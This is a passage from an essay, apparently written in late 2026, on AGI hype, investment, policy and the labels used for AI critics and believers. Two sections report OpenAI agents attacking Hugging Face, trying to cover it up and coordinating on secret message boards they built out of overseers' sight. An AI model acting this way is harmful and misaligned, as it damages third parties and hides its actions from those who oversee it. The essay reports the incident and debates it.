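Some of the narrowing began before the excitement about ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the variety of topics in AI papers had already stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in methods that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on social and ethical questions, and on health. Companies' money and chips can evidently narrow a field even when talk of AGI contributes little.

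Outside AI, the evidence of a change is weaker. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences, partly to test whether research within each field has become more alike. Many of the trends it tracks continued after 2022 much as before. The study is about scientists' use of language models, not about AGI as a goal, but its findings are a reason not to blame ChatGPT for every trend that was visible after its release.

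No data can confirm Chollet's figure of five to ten years, because that would require knowing what would have happened without OpenAI. His later statements also count against it. Six months after the podcast, he called OpenAI's o3 results on his puzzles a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024), and he has since brought forward his forecast for AGI. By his own measure, the company and the technology he had blamed for the delay produced a major advance. Other approaches might have done better with the same money, but nobody has shown that they would have.

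### How a promise becomes a commitment

The claim about money draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology change what people do, whether or not the promises are true. Suppose a company's founder says that a machine will soon do most human work. An investor who believes this pays for staff and chips. Rival investors back other companies for fear of missing out, and a government worries that another country will get there first. Once thousands of careers and billions of dollars depend on the promise, and anyone who drops out loses their place, people have to deliver what the founder predicted.

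Such promises sometimes come true because people act on them. Chip makers spent decades planning their products around Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. They did so partly because each expected its rivals to keep up.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts an unusual kind of hype. This "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check it now, and it can keep attracting money for years, whereas ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations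 between countries, human survival and what people today owe to future generations.

Promises of AGI are hard to prove wrong because they are vague enough for people to change the date or the definition. By contrast, if someone promises a better form of insulin and it doesn't work, everyone can see the failure. In September 2024, for example, Sam Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means between 2,000 and 5,000 days, the date falls anywhere from 2030 to 2038.

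Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology company. Belsunces Gonçalves says the explicit aim of that round was to pay for AGI research.

But the paper is theoretical. It analyses what leading figures said and wrote, so it is good evidence of what they promised but poor evidence of why investors paid. It also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is the point in dispute. A simpler explanation for much of the investment is that ChatGPT was a popular product. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about the related claim that warnings of extinction attract investment, arguing that ChatGPT could have caused both.

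If investors bought into OpenAI and Anthropic because of false claims about AGI, they still own part of fast-growing businesses. The companies could nonetheless be greatly overvalued, because revenue from programming tools doesn't show that a machine able to do every job is coming. The idea of deep hype fits distant promises much better than near-term ones. Demis Hassabis's talk of colonising the galaxy can't be checked any time soon, but a forecast that AI will replace a leading company's research staff in 2027 can be checked within about a year.

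### AGI as a cover for power

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now objects that this treats a political problem as a technical one, since countries would still have to cooperate and people who lost their homes would still need somewhere to live. It also says that advocates of AGI can claim it will find a solution without explaining how that solution would work, as people who proposed technical fixes for social problems in the past had to do.

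AI Now also considers who gains from talk of AGI. On the view that the route to AGI is more data and more chips, the few companies that already control both are the natural ones to build it, and governments should help them. There is a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its goals.

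The AI Now Institute says belief in AGI moves authority from people who know a subject to people who know AI. In one case, researchers reported in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work. The institute worries that nurses, for example, will have too little say in how hospitals use AI if everyone assumes a machine will soon know more than nurses do.

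In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They argue that the promise of future abundance gives leaders an excuse to neglect present needs. Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a small share of access to AGI, but this would not meet people's needs. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears a promise or threat of AGI to ask which problems the speaker wants to hide.

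It is sensible to ask who benefits from claims about AGI, but the answer can't settle whether the claims are true. These critics document who makes the claims and who stands to profit from them. They infer from those interests that AGI talk serves as a cover, but a person can benefit from a belief that is both sincere and true.

Some of the critics' evidence is also out of date. AI Now wrote in 2025 that companies were supporting their claims with tests of closed-ended questions, which are poor substitutes for real discoveries. AI has since settled mathematical questions that had been open for more than a century. But the worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on AGI being a myth. AI Now says that achieving AGI would concentrate power further, and a company with an automated research staff would be harder to regulate than one with a chatbot.

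### Extinction headlines and present harms

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It argued that attention is limited, so warnings about extinction leave less for biased software, false information and lost jobs.

This is the only one of the four claims that has been tested in a good experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

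If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should have become less worried about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
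| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these results supports the critics. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines made immediate harms seem less serious by 0.42 points out of 10. This effect was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants evidently paid attention to them. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

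The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't distract people from present harms. But participants rated each risk separately, so they never had to choose among them. A parliamentary committee with a fixed number of hearings does have to choose, as does a foundation with a limited budget. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which would be surprising if they were thinking of literal human extinction, so the ratings may partly reflect a general unease about AI.

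*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how AGI talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Better evidence would compare the share of research grants, hearings and regulators' staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after the extinction warnings of 2023. Without such figures, the claim that AGI talk leads institutions to neglect present harms rests on argument rather than data.

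The argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction has several steps that could fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* grants that technology executives can distract lawmakers when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. But it questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent, and whether more investment in AI would make anyone neglect its harms. It also points out that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of all harms, including extinction. A company using extinction as a distraction would have had no reason to restrict talk of it.

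The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. A society that can't agree on basic facts, for example, will find it harder to respond to a pandemic. If so, even someone who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to work on reducing false information.

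### Promises and laws

Hanna and Bender give two examples of AGI's influence on government. One is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed in January 2025. At the announcement, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The other is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that May. Promises of AGI may have helped the ban pass the House, but it did not become law because the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

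Legislators have often heard the opposing case too. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman described the dangers of advanced AI, Gary Marcus testified that AGI was not close. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears that AI threatened human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but gave more weight to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and terrorist content.

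Mathematicians gave governments similar advice on 2 June 2026. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, includes a recommendation to policymakers headed "Don't believe the hype". It says technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and that governments should consult experts, including mathematicians, before relying on press releases. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, complained that company publicity was distorting the image of mathematics, whose main goal is to expand human understanding. Harris (2026) makes the case at more length in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

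OpenAI had announced its solution of the unit distance problem a few weeks earlier, and Futurism presented the declaration as perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet to such claims. The declaration doesn't dispute OpenAI's result. Much of it is about what happens when AI is good at mathematics. It warns that mathematicians may choose questions because a machine can handle them, and that companies may use success on particular mathematical tasks to advertise general reasoning ability.

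The slogan was soon out of date. By August, the mathematician Benjamin Collas wrote that language models had begun to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. He considered theorems only the "residue" of mathematical work, however, and understanding its real product (Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). Howlett (2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*) reported that in September, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. On 16 September, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society sent its president a letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026).

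In fifteen weeks, mathematicians' most prominent warnings went from being about exaggerated claims to being about real and rapid change. Different people signed them, so the shift doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A government that read "Don't believe the hype" as a forecast would have been badly prepared for the autumn. If it had followed the practical advice to ask independent mathematicians, it would soon have learned that the results were real.

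### The bill to ban superintelligence and the climate reply

Talk of AGI has also led to demands for much stricter laws. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a new federal agency, but it has not become law.

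The bill fits poorly with the view that AGI talk mainly protects the industry, because a ban on superintelligence would stop the largest companies from building what they have raised money to build. AI Now wrote that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing, and that warnings of extinction help the companies by making their products seem powerful. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow might still help those companies. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, the presidential adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

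Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, 4 November 2026) think politicians and the press are worrying about the wrong danger. They call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless", conclude that the probability of an AI apocalypse must be minuscule, and see the race to build data centres as the greater threat. They expect AI to account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase, while the world needs to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade.

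Hattiangadi and colleagues argue against AGI on the grounds that nobody knows how to build it. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion by 2028 can't say exactly which improvements it requires, and any of those improvements could run into an obstacle, such as a gap in our understanding of the mind. Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why, if people can't design a machine more intelligent than themselves, the machines they build should be able to. These are good reasons to be uncertain about how to reach AGI, but that uncertainty doesn't make its probability close to zero. The next day, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is approaching, but it does make "baseless" too strong a word.

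Even a small probability of disaster might justify the attention given to AGI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. To show that data centres are the greater danger, Hattiangadi and colleagues would need to estimate how small the "minuscule" probability is.

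If AI accounted for 3% of energy consumption and its energy were about as dirty as the average, it would produce roughly 3% of the emissions from energy, equal to about a sixth of the required cut. Its share of emissions would be higher if most of the new supply came from coal and gas. AI's energy use would be a substantial obstacle to cutting emissions, but most of the reduction would have to come from other sources.

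Their account of how OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July is more convincing. Reports said the models had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that OpenAI trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards, gave them tasks that seemed impossible, and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. Describing the models as disobedient employees makes it easier to overlook the company's responsibility. Such dramatic talk could mislead a regulator, and that would matter whether or not AGI was close.

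### Ambitious goals, sincere warnings and claims that held up

Defenders of AGI as a goal can point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It came from DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI, and that distant goal helped to attract the researchers and the money. But AlphaFold also had the sort of goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, a specific scientific problem with a clear measure of success. The case suggests that a grand aim does little harm to research when people break it into problems they can test.

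Chollet's puzzles are similar. He wanted them to measure progress towards AGI and inspire new methods, and the prize he launched in 2024 required winners to publish their solutions. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that even this test, which Chollet meant to counter researchers all taking the same approach, has become another score for companies to chase.

Companies can also profit from warnings that they believe. In April 2026, Amodei repeated his fear of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that the company gave only a few partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. The warning may well have made the model sound impressive, but frightening the public is also risky for a company that needs customers and permission to build. Half of Americans are more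 concerned than excited about AI, and in 2025 opponents blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion. Local opposition has many causes, so warnings like Amodei's can't explain all of it.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Coxon left a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies. OpenAI lost sales by delaying the release of Astra for safety tests, although it advertised the model's abilities at the same time. Both actions are hard to explain as marketing alone, though neither shows that the warnings are correct.

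Some claims that sounded like hype were true. In May 2026, OpenAI boasted that AI had for the first time independently solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. Experts were still debating in June how large an advance this was, but AI solved much harder problems within months. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the Fields medallists' objections "will not age well" either. He points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and expects groups of them to work out what AI's proofs mean. He has an obvious interest in saying so, as AI companies do when describing their own results, but others can check whether he is right.

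A company's success with one claim is only weak evidence for its other claims. OpenAI was right about the unit distance problem, and outsiders could confirm that within weeks by checking the proof. Hassabis has suggested that AI could end all disease within five to ten years. If a government cut spending on hospitals or medical research because it believed him, it would not find out whether it was wrong until the 2030s.

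## Labels for critics and believers

People who doubt Hassabis's promise about disease may be called "sceptics", "denialists" or "Luddites", while those who believe it may be called "boosters", or "doomers" if they also think powerful AI could kill everyone. These labels don't distinguish between what people think AI can do now, what they expect from it later, and what they want companies and governments to do about it.

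### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted critics of AI into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that outsiders who write newsletters and post on social networks mostly think "AI is fake and sucks", while people who build or study AI mostly think it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, technology companies' plans to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He accused the outsiders of focusing on AI's weakest abilities while engineers improved its strongest ones.

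Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, who had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong and GPT-4 later got right. Newton associated Marcus with the view that language models were a folly and would soon collapse, as the market for NFTs (digital collectibles) had. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he had never held this view. He expected AGI to come eventually, and he wanted language models to be one tool among several in hybrid systems. He also thought language models were already dangerous, because people can use an unreliable AI to spread propaganda or aim weapons.

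Newton's labels combine two separate questions, how capable AI is and how dangerous it is. They don't fit Marcus, who thinks language models are overrated and dangerous, or someone who thinks the models are powerful and mostly safe. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, took another position, that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

Newton conceded that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake and sucks, but added that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do. Marcus compared this to blaming Taylor Swift because some murderers like her music. He has a point, since an argument doesn't get weaker when other people draw a silly conclusion from it.

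Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and considers himself a sceptic, responded with a much longer list in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024). He describes eight groups, puts Marcus in a category of his own, and asks whether Newton's phrase fits each group.

| Kind of sceptic | Typical view | Example | Does "fake and sucks" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models match patterns well but reason poorly, and scale alone won't produce AGI | François Chollet | No |
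| Neuroscientists and linguists | Models can reproduce the surface of language without understanding it | Ev Fedorenko | No |
| Critics of AI art and writing | Art expresses something essential about being human | Ted Chiang | No |
| Critics of AI in schools | AI tempts students to skip the thinking that school is for | Dan Meyer | No |
| Scholars of AI's social effects | AI is powerful, and companies use it in ways that harm people | Timnit Gebru | No |
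| "Neo-Luddites" | The business model and the effects on workers are bad, and AI may soon be scrap | Ed Zitron | Partly |
| Sceptics of AI doom | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but it won't kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan | No |
| Technical sceptics | AI's abilities and failures are worth studying closely | Simon Willison | No |
| Gary Marcus | Fits several of these groups at once | | No |

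When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI. Riley considers both neo-Luddite. Newton had apparently mistaken one noisy group for all sceptics.

Riley says several times that his list is his own impression, and it sorts people by profession as much as by belief. Readers can still check its descriptions, and Willison (2024), who is on the list, wrote that "Technical AI Skeptics" sounded right to him.

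The argument did little to make the participants more civil. Marcus reports in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton still thought his framing was fair after the replies, and Ongweso (2024) answered one insult with another in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*. But Newton was right that some critics ignore what AI can do. A year earlier, Willison (2023) had posted a warning that people who find AI useful stop listening to anyone who calls it useless, and that criticism of AI in general then loses credibility.

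### Rosenberg's denialists and Bender's reply

In late 2025, Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, used a harsher label, "denial". In *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), an essay for Big Think, he argued that society was entering this first stage of grief because people feared losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He made the case at length in a guest article for VentureBeat, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. After GPT-5 received mixed reviews that summer, he wrote, influencers declared that progress had hit a wall, that AI produced "slop", and that the whole industry was a bubble. He thought denial would leave people unprepared for AI that reads their emotions and manipulates them.

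Rosenberg was right about the wall, as the following year showed. His evidence against a bubble is much weaker. He cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025, but companies also increase investment during a bubble. He also cites McKinsey's finding that 20% of organisations get tangible value from generative AI, which suggests that most do not yet.

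In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Bender (2026) objected that Rosenberg was arguing with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers", and that his label portrays opponents of AI as frightened, ill-informed or wishful. The opponents she has in mind know what AI companies are building and don't want it. They organise against data centres, fight employers who impose automation on them, and help students see through marketing.

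Bender also answered Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. Mollick had said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam are missing from the discussion of how to limit its harms, and that he wished more of them would try as hard as possible to make it work. Bender replied that she has no duty to test companies' products for them. That is reasonable when the aim is to resist AI, because people don't need to master a chatbot to oppose a data centre. But Bender also rejects the premise that AI has "promise", and she and Alex Hanna have called AGI a myth. These are partly claims about what machines can do, and anyone who makes them needs the results of demanding tests, even if someone else runs the tests.

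### What someone would have to deny

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens draws on dictionaries to define denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts or consensus despite overwhelming proof. He points out that Rosenberg shifts from this meaning to "denial", an ordinary reaction to bad news, and so treats disagreement as a symptom of denial.

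By that definition, the word is fair only when the finding is settled and the person has seen the evidence and rejects it. People who insist that HIV doesn't cause AIDS usually meet both conditions. A person who has never tried a chatbot may not know what it can do.

Some claims about AI's present abilities do meet the standard. Anyone who says in December 2026 that language models can't prove anything new in mathematics contradicts proofs that computers have checked line by line. Stevens gives cruder examples, such as "nobody uses them" and "AI systems never improve". Anyone making such a claim has to name a model and a task, because "language models can't do arithmetic" was a good description of GPT-2. They also have to specify whether they mean particular questions or a whole type of question. When Newton pointed out that GPT-4 could answer Marcus's old examples, Marcus replied that companies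 train models on published examples and that the models still fail on slight variations. Testers can settle that by writing new variations.

Many harsh remarks about AI pass this test. AI still invents facts, and some of its writing is slop. Alpöge called the readable version of the Riemann proof slop, and nobody would accuse him of denying what Claude can do.

The claim that AGI is far off is a forecast, and holding to a mistaken forecast, even stubbornly, is different from denying an established finding. If anything, the consensus has been on the side of the people Rosenberg calls denialists. Most researchers in the AAAI's survey doubted that scale alone would produce AGI, and expert panels still put it decades away. The skeptics may be badly wrong, and the evidence of 2026 has moved against them.

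Whether people should resist AI depends on their values as well as on facts. A translator can't use a benchmark to decide whether to accept lower pay, nor can a town use one to decide whether it wants a data centre. People can still get the facts wrong, and a town that overestimates a data centre's water use should be told. People who resist AI often have a very high opinion of its abilities. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants to slow development because it expects AI to become very capable.

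In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk uses the label "denialism" for three types of article: those that say AI is incompetent, those that say it is only a "stochastic parrot" repeating patterns in its training data, and those that say it will have little economic effect. He calls the charge of incompetence the purest form of denialism and says it is plainly wrong, though he admits that chatbots make up quotations when he asks them for ones he only half remembers.

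The other two positions Mounk criticises should not be called denialism. He accepts that language models predict the next word from patterns in data, and disputes only what follows from this. He also accepts that large productivity gains had not appeared when he wrote, and attributes the delay to the time organisations need to adapt, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. If expecting a modest economic effect counted as denialism, most of the economists who forecast 2.5% growth would be denialists.

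### "Doomer", "booster", "cult" and "grift"

Rolling Stone India traces the label "AI Doomers" to May 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned of the technology's dangers and more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence letter about the risk of extinction. Sam Altman signed the letter while racing to build the technology, so the label covers him too. Monroe (2026) says in *The AGI Inquisition* that boosters and doomers are often the same people.

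"Doomer" suggests someone who is certain of disaster and has given up, which describes few of the people given the label. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Even a 15% chance would be an appalling risk, but survival would still be more than five times as likely as extinction. Scientists also haven't ruled out extinction from AI, so someone who gives it a substantial probability isn't rejecting a settled finding.

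"Booster" and "hypester" describe a behavior, promoting AI, and are fair when someone's claims repeatedly go beyond the evidence. Judging that requires checking each claim. Elon Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 failed, while OpenAI's similar-sounding boast about the unit distance problem was true. Bender uses "boosters", "doomers" and "tech bros" in the same essay in which she objects to "denialism", and a reader can't tell from any of these words which statements she thinks are false.

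A charge of grift is more serious, because it implies that the speaker takes people's money while knowing the claims are false. A failed prediction is not enough to prove this. Proof would require something like internal messages in which executives doubt what they tell investors. The word "con" in the title of Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, also implies deliberate deception.

Comparisons with religion are common too. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge says one might fairly call some attitudes in Silicon Valley cult-like, and Monroe compares attacks on critics to an inquisition against people who ask for evidence. The AI Futures Project, however, has moved its dates later as well as earlier and published the errors behind the changes, whereas contrary evidence should make no difference to a cult's beliefs. Other believers may be less open to evidence, which is a good reason to make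 the charge only against named people.

Monroe also says the believers dimly sense that energy shortages and local protests will end the AI boom, can't accept this, and lash out. Rosenberg said almost the same about the critics, except that what they can't accept is the loss of human cognitive supremacy. Both assume the other side is wrong and then explain why it can't see this, which doesn't help anyone find out whether AI will keep improving.

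### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they have to trust somebody, and they should consider what Anthropic gains from looking fast or careful. Anthropic also gained a great deal from the Riemann proof, but the proof required no such trust because other people could run the code.

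The weight of a statement depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose that a listener gives some danger a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company that profits from sounding powerful then announces the danger. If it would do so 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5:

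1/9 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17, a chance of about 14%

Next, suppose an employee gives up a fortune to say the same thing. If 5% of employees would do this when the danger was real and 1% when it wasn't, the odds rise fivefold:

1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56, a chance of about 36%

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If a company would issue the warning whether or not it was true, listeners should ignore it and stay at 10%. They should not drop to zero, because a motive for saying something isn't evidence that it is false.

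A speaker's motive is irrelevant to an argument that others can check. Stevens has written extensively in support of intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer, which biologists overwhelmingly reject. That is a reason not to take his word about biology, but anyone can check his point about "denialism" by comparing a dictionary with Rosenberg's essay. Rosenberg's job is also a reason to check his figures, but not a reason to dismiss his argument. Stevens calls the label "poisoning the well", which means prejudicing an audience against people before it hears them.

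*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses large AI companies of trying to block free open-source rivals by calling AI dangerous. Some companies may well do this. But the danger of a freely available model depends on what people can do with it, which testers can examine without knowing anyone's motives.

Journalists disagreed over the same point after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned of extinction. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed. But the idea is older than that industry. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, complains that surprisingly many progressive critics dismissed the warnings as marketing, and that none explained how an employee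 who quits and denounces a company could be advertising it.

Futrelle's label needs the same care as Rosenberg's. Independent researchers had documented how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built. Someone who read that report and still called the attack a publicity stunt would be a denier in the strict sense. But Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. People can reject that judgement about the future without denying anything that happened.

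### Harassment and the "anti-tech" label

Some critics have faced harassment as well as insults. Monroe reported in September 2026 that attacks on the work and character of Gebru, Bender and the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij were increasing, and that much of the abuse was misogynistic. *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* describes an earlier campaign against Gebru that gained momentum through anonymous accounts. Many of these were created around the time of her dismissal, and she suspected they were fake. Monroe says that companies "surely" orchestrated part of the new wave, but he offers no evidence, and such abuse can happen without companies organizing it.

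Marcus says that ridicule from Altman, Musk, LeCun and others brought him a lot of hate mail from their followers. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* adds that some sceptics' careers have been severely damaged. It also says that critics proudly accept the insult "Luddite", which originally referred to English workers who broke machines.

Labels are more dangerous when the police use them. In December 2025, an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. Its examples included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional war against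 thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. It listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest protected by the US constitution, as an indicator of risk, although the centre admitted that it had no specific information about any planned attack in the area.

Police should take threats of arson seriously, and GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) shows that extremism researchers are concerned too. But so many Americans are worried about AI that criticism of it barely helps identify the few who might attack a building. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* objects that the label "anti-tech extremism" lumps together people worried about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power. Enthusiasts may also be making extremism worse. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), experts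 say that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation.

By autumn the labelling had reached the federal government. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) reports that President Trump began blaming China for opposition to AI, and that two days later the Justice Department warned that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The notice named no particular protests, so Klippenstein infers its connection with AI from the timing.

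Companies are involved as well. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on one company's project in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal agencies to share more information about US citizens with each other.

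### Ranking sceptics, or naming claims

Praising some critics can also disparage others. Dan Williams's term "responsible AI scepticism" implies that other sceptics are irresponsible, although he does say which views he excludes. The essay in The Algorithmic Bridge goes further, praising Melanie Mitchell, Chollet and Narayanan as a "responsible opposition" and saying that readers can easily ignore sceptics who object to technological progress on principle, because they tend to be ignorant as well as irrelevant. It doesn't name any of the sceptics it dismisses, so readers can't check whether the description is fair.

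Such rankings may reflect tone more than accuracy. Marcus and Chollet both said progress had stalled not long before a much better model arrived. Chollet publicly acknowledged the advance, which is a good reason to trust him, but giving him credit for that doesn't require a special category of person. A commenter on the essay, apparently Mitchell, said she would rather be called an "AI scientist" than an "AI skeptic", since testing claims is already a scientist's job.

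The alternative to labelling people is to name the claim. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) takes a small step towards this by separating AI safety from "AI doom", although "doom" is still a sneer. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a related point about protest, arguing that "AI" doesn't refer to any one thing and that treating it as a single agent inadvertently reinforces the companies' hype and power. A campaign against one data centre or one use of facial recognition is directed at people who can respond to it.

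| Instead of | Say that the person | Then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Denialist | thinks language models can't solve new problems in physics | Which problems, and which models have tried? |
| Sceptic | expects no AGI before 2045 | What counts as AGI, and what would bring the date forward? |
| Doomer | gives extinction from AI a 15% chance by 2036 | By what steps, and what would lower the figure? |
| Booster | expects AI to replace a company's research staff in 2027 | What should be visible by mid-2027? |
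| Grifter | told investors something untrue | What did the person know at the time? |
| Anti-tech extremist | opposes a data centre because of its water use, or threatened to burn it down | Which of the two? |

These descriptions are too long for a headline, and "sceptical" or "bullish" is enough for a forecast with a date. But longer descriptions can show agreement that the labels hide. Newton and Marcus both thought that AI needed a dedicated regulator, that nobody could guarantee it would behave honestly or harmlessly, and that society should prepare for far more dangerous systems. Marcus would have bet heavily that language models were reaching diminishing returns, but he would not have bet "the entire species" on it. He thought that even a 5% chance of being wrong justified starting work on a global treaty.
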